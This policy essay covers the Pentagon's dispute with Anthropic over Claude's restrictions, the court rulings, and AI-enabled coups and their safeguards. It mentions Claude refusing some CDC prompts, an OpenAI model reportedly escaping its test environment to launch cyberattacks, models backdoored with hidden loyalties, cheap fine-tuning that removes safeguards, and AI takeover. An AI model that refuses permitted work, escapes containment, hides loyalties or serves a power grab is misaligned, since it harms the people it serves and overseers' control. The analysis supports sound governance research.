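In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

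Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him three days to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defense. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. On March 3 Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Pentagon staff then had 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

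### Why two opposite rulings can both stand

Challenges under each law go to a different court, so Anthropic sued twice. It won in California on August 27 and lost in Washington, D.C., on September 25.

| | Judge Lin, California | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 law on military computer systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | Any person |
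| What conduct counts | Sabotage and similar covert acts | Also "manipulating" a product so as to deny its use, whatever the motive |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Lin found that a company that openly insists on contract terms is not a saboteur. She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. He had not explained why milder measures would fail. Pentagon rules assign the risk assessment to the intelligence under secretary, but Hegseth's came from Emil Michael, the official who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. On March 4, a day after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

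The Washington judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the 2010 law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). They held that the 2018 law is broader and that Congress had given them sole power to review decisions made under it. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior "with noble intentions," but wrote that the definition depends on what the company does, not why.

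Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had aimed the law at deceptive, subversive acts, and she warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would also have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, similarly argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling could turn a protection against foreign spies into a way to coerce American suppliers. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for basing key parts of its ruling on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a narrower meaning.

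The two courts do contradict each other about the government's motive. Both rulings can still take effect, because they concern different orders. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work on them, but Lin's ruling blocks the wider ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic and the government-wide ban. (The government's lawyers had already conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors all business with the company.)

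On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, supported the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The court had not decided by November 20. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, since it had reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018.

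Even a complete victory in court would not let Anthropic restrain the military. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice," and Anthropic never argued otherwise. Her ruling protected the company from punishment for refusing two uses of its AI, but it does not prevent the Pentagon from using another company's AI for those purposes.

### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

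The government's main argument is about democracy. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defense secretary, but neither can dismiss the head of a private company. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and said that "unelected tech executives" would not determine the fate of the armed forces. The appeals court agreed with much of this. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the majority as writing that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks."

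There is also the practical objection that a commander under attack may not have time to call a company for permission to cross a red line. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to make such calls in real time. He was also alarmed that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports in the court record identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

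Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Thayer argues that the military faces uncertainty whenever an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology." The appeals court's majority shared this concern, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), and described the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing important operations to fail. A commercial version of Claude had already rejected some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, though Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

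Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement," according to the radio station WFMD. If so, Anthropic's restrictions on these two uses would have limited the Pentagon little in practice, and the dispute was mainly about who would interpret them. The United States had taken the same position in the talks on autonomous weapons, where it accepted human control as a principle but resisted letting others define it.

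Anthropic agreed that the military makes military decisions. It said it was only declining to sell a product for jobs the product could not do safely, as a manufacturer might refuse to certify an engine for a use it wasn't designed for. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The company also could not access deployed copies of Claude, so it could not have switched one off during a battle. The appeals court answered that the Pentagon will keep needing new versions, and that Anthropic shapes each one in training.

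The democratic argument is strong against a company that wants to approve individual operations, but weaker against one that states its terms in advance and lets the customer leave. It also assumes that "lawful" is a real limit, when the Pentagon's own lawyers decide first what the law allows, often in secret, and judges are reluctant to overrule them in wartime. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges weighed the financial harm to "a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing the military's AI supply "during an active military conflict." Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the decision a "resounding victory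 for military readiness."

### What the other suppliers did

At the February meeting, Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. The Pentagon had signed similar agreements with OpenAI in June 2025 and with Google and Elon Musk's xAI in July. Axios reported in February 2026 that xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for work on classified systems.

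OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the ban on Anthropic. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) also lists red lines, against mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. But the contract language OpenAI published allowed its AI to be used for all lawful purposes. It barred the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon writes that policy, Directive 3000.09, so it could loosen this limit without asking OpenAI. In March, after public criticism, OpenAI added a clause against intentionally using its system for domestic surveillance of Americans.

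OpenAI argued that its technical safeguards made its deal stronger than a list of forbidden uses. It would run the models in the cloud, keep control of its own safety software and involve staff with security clearances. This could let OpenAI see more of how the military uses its models than Anthropic could. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in an internal memo, though his company had just lost the military's business to OpenAI. Outsiders cannot tell who is right because they cannot see what the safeguards block.

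The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, an AI platform for its staff, in December 2025 with Google's Gemini as the first model. In April 2026 The Information reported that Google had also agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI on classified work for any lawful government purpose. Under the reported contract, the system was not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google had no right to veto lawful decisions.

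In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google let its contract expire and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. Other companies, including Palantir, continued working on Maven. In February 2025, less than seven years after publishing the principles, Google deleted the list of applications it would not pursue. It could do this by editing a web page. Hassabis and Manyika (2025), two of its senior executives, wrote in *Responsible AI* that countries were competing for AI leadership and that democracies should lead.

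One company's refusal limits a government only if the others refuse too, or if switching is difficult. Suppose four companies can each do a job, and each has an 80% chance of refusing it. If they decide independently, the chance that all four refuse is 41%. If each has a 50% chance of refusing, it is 6%. Real companies do not decide independently, and the Pentagon's response to Anthropic affected the others' choices. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures against it could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, so any executive considering the same position now knows what it might cost. Companies could try to refuse together, but competition law might treat that as an illegal boycott.

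Acting in their personal capacities, some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, their employers' rival, while those employers were doing business with the Pentagon. If enough employees refused to do such work, the Pentagon would find it harder to switch suppliers, but they had not stopped either company from signing a deal.

Switching does take time. The Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Claude, and in April, while Anthropic was still fighting its designation, news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using the company's new Mythos model. A company well ahead of its rivals has bargaining power. With superhuman AI that lead could be much larger, and a refusal would matter more because the government would have no substitute. But the government would then also have a much stronger reason to compel the company to supply the technology, as Hegseth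 had threatened to do.

### Do companies keep promises about their own conduct?

A company's red lines also depend on the company sticking to them. AI developers have published rules for how they will handle dangerous models, and Anthropic has kept at least one promise and dropped at least one other.

In 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause training if its safety measures fell behind what its models could do. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger security and tighter limits on help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but it could no longer rule that out. The policy worked as intended, but Anthropic still released the model.

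On February 24, 2026, the day Amodei met Hegseth, Anthropic published a third version of the policy, which dropped the company's commitment to pause unilaterally. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while less careful ones continued, the world could end up less safe. In place of the commitment, it promised to publish safety goals and regular risk reports, and it presented some stricter measures as recommendations for the whole industry.

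OpenAI had already made some of its safeguards conditional. Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, say publicly that it was making the adjustment, and judge for itself that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

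Both companies reasoned like states in a trust dilemma, which hold back only if they expect their rivals to do the same. Anthropic's behavior that week shows that competition weakens some promises more than others. It gave up a commitment that might have taken it out of the race, but kept two narrow restrictions even though they lost it a major customer. After refusing the Pentagon, it could still sell Claude to almost everyone else, whereas pausing training would have put its whole business at risk.

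### Limits trained into a model

A company can also try to build its red lines into the AI. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave and that the company uses in training. One of its few absolute rules is that Claude must never help anyone seize illegitimate and extreme control over society. More broadly, Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Anthropic says this applies even to its own requests.

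Claude is supposed to judge whether a bid for power is legitimate by considering how someone is gaining it, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. These are sensible questions, but a government can hide the answers. An official could break a plan into harmless-looking tasks, or falsely tell Claude that a court had approved it. Claude usually sees only what its users show it, which may not be enough to tell a lawful emergency measure from the start of a coup.

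Trained refusals could still help restrain officials, because a model can refuse as soon as someone asks, while a contract works only if somebody notices a breach and complains. But several people can remove the refusals.

Anthropic itself can change Claude's red lines, since it writes the constitution and can train the next version of Claude on a different one. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and Anthropic says some specialized models do not fully fit it. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, already has fewer safeguards than the commercial model. Its monitoring software records a risk score for each prompt but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot read the scores. Lin's order also shows that a developer will readily remove refusals that get in a government's way. After the trouble at the Centers for Disease Control, Anthropic worked promptly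 to make the model usable for the agency's mission.

Anyone who holds a model's weights can retrain it. Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed most of the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with only ten training examples, for less than 20 cents (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, 2023). They did this without the weights, through a retraining service that OpenAI sold to customers. Developers have since added protections to such services, but these do not prevent retraining by someone who has a private copy of the model.

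Anthropic's constitution also limits how far Claude should resist. If Claude has strong evidence that someone has stolen its weights, it should stop helping. Even then, it should not deceive people, sabotage their work, or resist being retrained or shut down. This rule lets people correct mistakes in Claude's values, but a government that took the weights could expect Claude to refuse at first and then submit to retraining.

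### AI that follows the law

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose a limit that depends less on one company's values. Developers would design AI agents to obey a core set of laws, including constitutional and criminal law, even when the person in charge orders otherwise. They fear "AI henchmen," loyal agents that will break the law whenever that helps their user. They consider obedience to the law especially important in government, because officials who replaced human staff with obedient AI would no longer have subordinates who might refuse an illegal order.

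This proposal answers part of the government's complaint about Anthropic. Elected legislators write the law, so a law-following model would not impose a company's private morality on the armed forces. It would also be compatible with "any lawful use," at least in principle.

For the same reason, it would not have settled the dispute. Anthropic objected to surveillance that it thought existing law might permit, such as using AI to combine scattered information about Americans on a huge scale. No American law bans autonomous weapons as a class, either. A law-following model would assist with both uses until Congress prohibited them. It would restrain a government that breaks the law, but would do much less to restrain one that can change the law or get its own lawyers to reinterpret it.

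Someone would also have to decide whose interpretation the model follows. If it defers to the government's lawyers, it gives little protection when those lawyers approve everything. If it relies on its own reading, it could refuse a lawful order during a war, the failure that worried the appeals court. The court's reasoning might even let the Pentagon treat such a refusal as a supply chain risk. Under the majority's reading of the 2018 law, a supplier can pose that risk without a bad motive, just by shaping a model to deny some uses.

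O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want the law itself to require law-following AI, particularly for government work. A requirement passed by Congress would bind every supplier, so the Pentagon could not escape it by switching suppliers. It would still have to cover what happens after delivery, because an agency with its own copy of a model could retrain it on a classified network, where the developer could not see the change and the public might never hear of it. To prevent that, somebody outside the agency would need the right to inspect the model in use and the power to stop the agency from using an altered one.

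## What restrains leaders within their own country, and would superhuman AI remove it?

A law on government AI works only if people can make the government obey it. Some politicians think a good leader makes such enforcement unnecessary. On September 14, 2026, President Trump wrote that the only "control or 'guardrails'" AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Scribner, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, 2026). Rendall and colleagues cite a New York Times article with a headline to the same effect.

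Trump was rejecting calls from the heads of AI companies for a slowdown and stronger regulation. He was talking about rules for those companies and did not discuss what would restrain a president. But if a president's judgment replaces the rules, that judgment also becomes the main limit on how the president uses AI.

Trump's own judgment changed several times in 14 months. In July 2025 he said "You have to have a federal rule and regulation" (quoted in Foundation for American Innovation, *Be It Enacted*, 2025). In May 2026 he called off an executive order on AI hours before he was due to sign it (Binkley and O'Brien, *Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*, 2026). In June he issued two directives that *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes as a more cautious approach. In late July, after an OpenAI model escaped its test environment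 and launched thousands of cyberattacks, he told a reporter "We're looking at controls" (Mitchell, *Trump Reveals If He’s Looking at AI Controls*, 2026). Less than seven weeks later he said a smart president was enough. Leaders should change their minds when the facts change, but other people can't plan around a limit that changes this often.

### The case for trusting leaders

Leaders' experience and motives are a better reason to rely on them than their intelligence. Most have spent decades working under rules and have come to accept many of them. They care about their reputations and how historians will judge them. They also know that any limit they break will be weaker when a successor takes office.

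*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives two American examples of this kind of restraint. George Washington and most of his successors chose not to seek a third term. The Senate has kept the filibuster, which lets a minority block most bills, although a simple majority could abolish it. The paper adds that nobody yet knows who will be able to seize power with AI, so even powerful people have a reason to support rules against doing so.

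Superhuman AI might also reduce leaders' temptation to take other people's wealth, because a leader who can already buy almost anything has little need to steal. Rendall and colleagues note that very rapid growth could largely remove scarcity as a cause of conflict, though they also cite a philosopher who doubts that AI can end scarcity.

A simple example shows how much economic growth might deter a leader from seizing total control. Suppose each tenfold increase in wealth adds one unit to a leader's satisfaction. Seizing control would make the leader 100 times richer, a gain of two units, while a failed attempt would end in prison. If the leader now has ten times as much as a prisoner, failure would mean a loss of one unit, and the attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 33%. Suppose growth then makes the leader 100 times richer, while prisons stay the same. Success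 would still add two units, but the leader would lose three by failing, so the chance of success must be above 60%.

Abundance discourages the leader in this example because the leader has more to lose if an attempt fails. That works only if other people can defeat the attempt and punish the leader. If AI raised the chance of success to 90%, the leader would try in either economy.

Abundance also cannot satisfy every ambition, because only one person can rule a country, however rich it becomes. Davidson and colleagues point out that a leader might also seize power to advance an ideology, or because they believe that leaving power to others would end in catastrophe. A leader with that belief could be dangerous despite having excellent intentions.

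The tradition against third terms for American presidents was a self-imposed limit, and it lasted for well over a century partly because parties and voters enforced it. When Ulysses Grant tried for a third term in 1880, the Republican convention chose someone else. Theodore Roosevelt tried in 1912 and lost the election. The tradition failed in 1940, when Franklin Roosevelt, a popular president, challenged it during the crisis of war in Europe. His party nominated him and voters elected him, and they did so again in 1944. The country then wrote a two-term limit into the Constitution in 1951.

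### How the English government learned to keep its promises

Economists who study government have another reason to doubt that good character is enough. Rulers face the same commitment problem with their subjects that rising states face with their rivals.

*Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) examines this problem in seventeenth-century England. The Stuart kings were often short of money. They forced wealthy subjects to lend to them, sometimes failed to repay, and dismissed judges who ruled against them. Bankers who lent to the Crown had little more than the king's promise to repay, and in 1672 Charles II suspended most payments to them.

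After the revolution of 1688 drove out James II, Parliament took firm control of taxation and began to meet every year. Within a few years it was backing new loans with specific taxes. A law of 1701 stopped the monarch from dismissing judges at will. North and Weingast argue that these institutions let the government commit credibly to property rights. Their evidence comes from the capital markets, where the government's debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million nine years later, while the interest rate on its long-term loans fell sharply during the 1690s.

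The new king, William III, had less freedom than the Stuarts but could borrow far more, because lenders no longer depended on his goodwill. North and Weingast, quoted in PolicyEd's *Credible Commitments*, write that a rule has very different effects depending on whether the ruler can readily revise it. Economic historians still debate how much of the change in borrowing came from the constitution rather than from party politics and better tax collection.

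Parliament could hold William to these terms because he needed its taxes to fight France and it had just helped replace the previous king. The arrangement would have been much weaker if he could have paid for an army without taxpayers.

### Why citizens have to act together

Parliament's powers were only rules, so something had to stop a later government from ignoring them. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, argues that limits on officials last only if they are self-enforcing, meaning that officials find it in their own interest to respect them. Officials will do so if they expect citizens to act together against a breach. Acting together is hard because each citizen wants to know what the others will do before taking the risk.

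In a simple game with illustrative numbers, a ruler tries to take 3 from each of two groups. A group that resists loses 1, and resistance works only if both groups resist.

| Your group's choice | If the other group resists | If the other group submits |
|---|---|---|
| Resist | −1 | −4 |
| Submit | −3 | −3 |

Each group should resist if it thinks the other is more than 33% likely to do the same. More generally, if a group loses c by resisting and the ruler would take L from it, that likelihood must be above c/L. States may face the same kind of trust dilemma in a race to build AI. The ruler leaves both groups alone if everyone expects resistance and robs them both if everyone expects submission, even though the groups' strength and opinions of the ruler are the same in both cases.

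The ruler can often do better by dividing the groups. Suppose the ruler takes 3 from one group and gives 1 of that to the other. If the favored group helped the victims, it would lose the gift and bear the cost of resisting, so it has a selfish reason to help only if it thinks it is more than 67% likely to be the next victim.

A written constitution can help by defining in advance what counts as a breach. People who disagree about almost everything else can agree that a president has stayed past the last legal day or has closed the legislature, so each can expect the others to react too. Vague limits help much less, because the ruler's supporters can deny that a breach has happened.

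### What presidents do when their time is up

Term limits are a good test of this theory because almost everyone knows when a president is supposed to leave. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) studied every country it could with presidential term limits after 2000, except some very small or unusual ones. It found 234 occasions in 106 countries when a president's final term was due to end, and 60 serious attempts to evade the limit.

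Those 60 attempts are about a quarter of the 234 occasions. Versteeg and colleagues put the share at about one-third of the presidents who reached the end of their terms. The share is higher presumably because some presidents had left office early. Outside the strongest democracies, about half tried to stay. Roughly two-thirds of the attempts succeeded.

| Main method | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
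| Amend the constitution | 40 | 60% |
| Persuade the courts to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 83% |
| Install a successor the president can control | 6 | 33% |
| Write a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 100% |
| Delay the election | 3 | 100% |

These presidents amended the constitution, replaced it or found an interpretation that favored them, and none openly ignored it. Leaders who had first come to power through democratic elections made 46 of the 60 attempts.

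Courts rarely stopped presidents who tried to stay in office past their term limits. Only Colombia's Constitutional Court succeeded, blocking a third term for Álvaro Uribe in 2010; a court in Niger tried and failed. In 30% of the cases where the president managed to stay, courts helped. Broad popular resistance defeated most of the failed attempts, often through coalitions of opposition parties, students, unions and clergy. In Burkina Faso and Paraguay, protesters set fire to the legislature.

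Most presidents who reached their limits left on time, and some surely did so out of principle. But we cannot tell from the record which of them wanted to stay and expected to fail. Jerry Rawlings of Ghana later admitted that he had wanted to stay but never tried because he knew it would not work. Versteeg and colleagues do not count his case as an attempt to stay, and without his admission it would have looked like self-restraint. In Zambia, Frederick Chiluba's supporters campaigned hard for a third term, and he withdrew his support the day before a bill was due in parliament, when he realized the bill might lose.

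Leaders may also be more willing to obey a limit that demands less of them. Dixon and Landau (2020) argue in *Constitutional End Games* that would-be authoritarian presidents are more likely to step down if they can run again later, and that rivals can grow stronger while they are out of office. This makes a temporary ban easier to enforce than a permanent one like the American limit. A temporary ban would be risky with superhuman AI, because a president who left office but kept control of the most capable systems might give up little power.

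### When soldiers and officials say no

Citizens can resist only if the people with weapons are unwilling to crush them. On May 18, 1989, Chinese commanders ordered Major General Xu Qinxian to lead the 38th Group Army into Beijing, where huge crowds of protesters were demanding political reform. Xu refused, and a military court later sentenced him to five years in prison. Other officers led his army to Beijing. On the night of June 3, troops began shooting their way into the city, killing at least hundreds of people.

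Xu's refusal failed because too few other commanders joined him. Two years later, during the coup attempt in Moscow, many people refused at the same time. Boris Yeltsin was leading the opposition from the Russian parliament building, and tens of thousands of civilians had gathered outside. The plotters planned to storm the building, but officers in the KGB's elite Alpha unit would not attack, and several senior generals also held back. The coup collapsed the next day.

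Civilian officials can obstruct a leader too. Davidson and colleagues cite the "Saturday Night Massacre" of October 1973, when President Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general refused and resigned. His deputy also refused, but the next official in line carried out the order. The refusals caused such an outcry that Nixon had to accept a new prosecutor, and he resigned ten months later.

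In Beijing and Washington the leader replaced the people who refused. Refusal therefore works best when replacements are hard to find, or when it warns the public and gives others time to act. A government with enough loyal machines would not need human replacements.

### How superhuman AI could make refusal useless

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which advanced AI could help a small group seize power, even in an established democracy.

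The most direct way to remove these restraints is to replace people with AI systems loyal to one leader, like the "AI henchmen" that O'Keefe and colleagues fear. A president could insist, as commander in chief, that military robots obey presidential orders. During an international crisis, the armed forces might accept a system trained to obey both the law and the president, with no clear rule for when the two conflict. In some situations, that system would follow an illegal order. In civilian agencies, AI staff would not resign, talk to reporters or stall on an order.

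Leaders who try to rule through someone else have long had trouble controlling that person. In the term-limit study, four of the six attempts to install a controllable successor failed, since a human successor can develop ambitions of their own. A loyal AI system could also solve this problem, because it would not need to have ambitions.

AI systems could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve an institution while working for someone else. The head of an AI company could order its internal systems to build this loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models could pass it on to their successors, and eventually to systems that the army buys. Researchers have already trained models to behave normally until they see a particular trigger. Davidson and colleagues say that today's versions are basic and easy to discover, and that creating them takes a lot of technical work. They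 expect both obstacles to shrink if AI takes over most AI research, because few humans would then be watching.

The third danger is exclusive access. A few officials or executives might keep the best systems to themselves on grounds of security, and use them to plan strategy, hack into military equipment or search the law for loopholes. Those loopholes could be valuable, since every president in the term-limit study stayed in office, or tried to, without openly defying the constitution. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI research becomes fully automated, better software alone will produce as much progress as the previous three years. A company or agency four months ahead could then have far more capable AI advisers than the courts and legislators trying to check it.

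AI could also weaken the bargain that held William III to his promises. Governments that rely on oil revenue tend to be less accountable than those that need their citizens' taxes. A government that raised most of its money from a few AI companies could become less accountable in the same way.

In the game with two groups, better surveillance would make each group lose more by resisting. If that loss rose from 1 to 2, each group would have to think the other was 67% likely to resist, instead of 33%, before resisting itself. Propaganda could make each group think the other was less likely to resist by making everyone feel alone. If the ruler's machines could defeat both groups together, neither would have any reason to resist, even if it were sure the other would.

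### Reasons to doubt that a coup would work

A government that seized power with AI would still depend on other people and countries for some time. Its data centers would need imported chips, electricity, spare parts and repairs. Workers could strike and foreign suppliers could stop deliveries. These disruptions would matter a great deal in a struggle that lasted years, but much less in the first weeks, when the new rulers could use the chips they already had.

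A leader's domestic rivals might also have powerful AI. Davidson and colleagues note that only four groups trained the most expensive models between 2000 and 2020, but more than 20 have done so since. A president who controlled one company's systems could face a legislature, an army or state governments with systems almost as good. However, they expect the number of leading developers to fall because of rising costs, faster progress at the frontier and possible government centralization. A president might also be able to use emergency powers to take control of several companies at once.

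Slow adoption is probably the strongest objection for the next few years. Generals do not want weapons that might turn on them, and a robot army would face the same delays as any new weapon. But a coup does not require an automated army. Davidson and colleagues point out that 60 troops overthrew the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and that ten soldiers returned Rawlings to power in Ghana in 1981. These small groups succeeded because the rest of the army did not stop them.

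Automating some well-chosen units could therefore remove most of the protection that refusal provides. Suppose an illegal order needs the cooperation of ten units, and each has an 80% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is 11%. If loyal AI replaces eight of them, it rises to 64%. Real units watch each other, so the true figures would differ.

A plotter would also have to trust the AI. A commenter on a forum version of the report *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who attempts a coup this way would make it easier for AI systems to seize power, because the plotter could not easily use humans to keep them under control. That risk might deter a cautious leader, but it would not deter an overconfident one, and the result could then be a loss of control over the AI as well as a coup.

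### Keeping other people necessary

Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards meant mostly to keep leaders dependent on other people's cooperation. They argue that no single person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Important orders could require approval from several senior officials, and judges might have a veto. The armed forces should buy AI from more than one developer, so that the same hidden loyalties are not built into all their systems. Legislators and oversight bodies should also have access to advanced AI, because they cannot check a government whose systems they do not understand.

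Davidson and colleagues also want government AI to obey the law and stay out of party politics. Training a model to refuse orders that break these rules can help, but someone could retrain it, so they propose measures to catch tampering. Different teams would handle different stages of development. Several people would hold a digital fingerprint of the finished model and use it to check that nobody had altered the model. Independent auditors would look for hidden loyalties, with access to both the model and its training data. Having the training data appears to help, since in an experiment they cite, teams with the data found an objective that researchers had deliberately hidden in a model, while a team without it did not.

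Some of these measures would be expensive or awkward. A robot that must wait for three approvals may be useless against an incoming missile, so the rule would need an exception for defense against foreign attack. A president could try to exploit that exception. Giving more people access to dangerous systems also makes theft more likely. Limits on using military AI inside the country look more practical, because domestic operations can usually wait for approval.

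Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power. They think the safeguards would still reduce the danger considerably, because many leaders would take an easy opportunity for a coup but would not work for years to create one. This seems right for opportunists, but a determined leader with a loyal legislative majority could dismantle the safeguards legally, as most of the successful presidents in the term-limit study did.

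### Can domestic law bind a government that no foreign power can coerce?

Domestic law can bind a government that nobody outside the country can threaten, as long as its leaders still need people who are free to refuse them. Nixon accepted a new prosecutor and Uribe stepped down because judges, legislators, officials and voters controlled things they needed, including money, votes and obedience, not because a foreign army forced them. That dependence is enough to make a law a binding limit on a leader under the definition used here.

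Law has a large advantage over a good president because a statute can outlast a change of leader or a change in the same leader's aims, the type shift problem that makes personal promises so unreliable. But a statute cannot create independent people to uphold it where there are none. China's constitution limited its president to two terms until 2018, when the national legislature removed the limit by 2,958 votes to two, with three abstentions.

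Even a healthy democracy may not defend everyone. Citizens have the strongest reasons to resist when they expect to be the next victims. They may not resist if the government turns its AI on an unpopular minority, and they are even less likely to if it uses AI against people in another country. Domestic law is therefore a better safeguard against a dictator at home than against a popular government that wants to dominate foreigners.

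Timing also matters more than it did in the past. Parliament could bargain with William III after he took the throne because he still needed its money. A legislature that waited until a president had a loyal AI workforce would have much less to bargain with. Legislatures would therefore have to pass these laws, and set up ways to check that they are followed, while the army and the civil service still depend on people.

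## Do binding limits hold better, and could they be enforced on superhuman AI?

Domestic law can restrain a country's leaders, but binding the country itself usually takes a treaty. Governments break treaties too, so treaties face the same three tests as self-restraint: whether a government keeps the limit when tempted to break it, whether new leaders keep it, and whether others can tell if it is being kept.

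### Do treaties change what states do?

In 2022 a team led by Steven Hoffman, a Canadian researcher in global health law, published a review of treaties' effects in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The team searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that measured those effects. The studies covered 53 treaties, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* To compare effects on outcomes as different as child labor and pollution, the team converted the results to Z-statistics, which show how far a result is from what chance alone would produce.

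In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman report that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Those on security, human rights, the environment, humanitarian crises and maritime issues had no measurable effect. The studies even linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to more child labor, perhaps because repressive governments won praise for signing it and faced few consequences for ignoring it.

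Outside trade and finance, the only treaty design choice that seemed to help was enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. If the same is true of AI, exposing violations will achieve little unless someone punishes them.

This does not show that security treaties are useless. Researchers have studied few of them rigorously, and nobody can observe the wars that would have happened without them. A Z-statistic also reflects both the size of an effect and the strength of the evidence for it. A treaty that prevented one nuclear war in 50 years would be extremely valuable but might never show up in data like these.

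Poirier and Hoffman also report that treaties seemed to do better when fewer countries negotiated them, which favors starting with the United States and China. They also report larger effects when studies measured from a treaty's signing rather than from its later entry into force. Negotiating and promising may therefore change behavior before a treaty takes legal effect, and a public pledge might have some of the same effect.

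Governments obey most treaties even when nobody threatens to punish them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, argue that this may be because most treaties ask governments to change little. They imagine a school board member who counts mistakes at concerts and finds that orchestras play just as accurately after losing most of their rehearsals. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, not realizing that the orchestras have switched to easier music.

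Governments also choose treaties they can easily keep. The first SALT agreement, in 1972, froze American and Soviet land-based missile launchers at about the number each side already had or was building. SALT II, in 1979, still allowed the two countries to increase their nuclear weapons by 50–70%.

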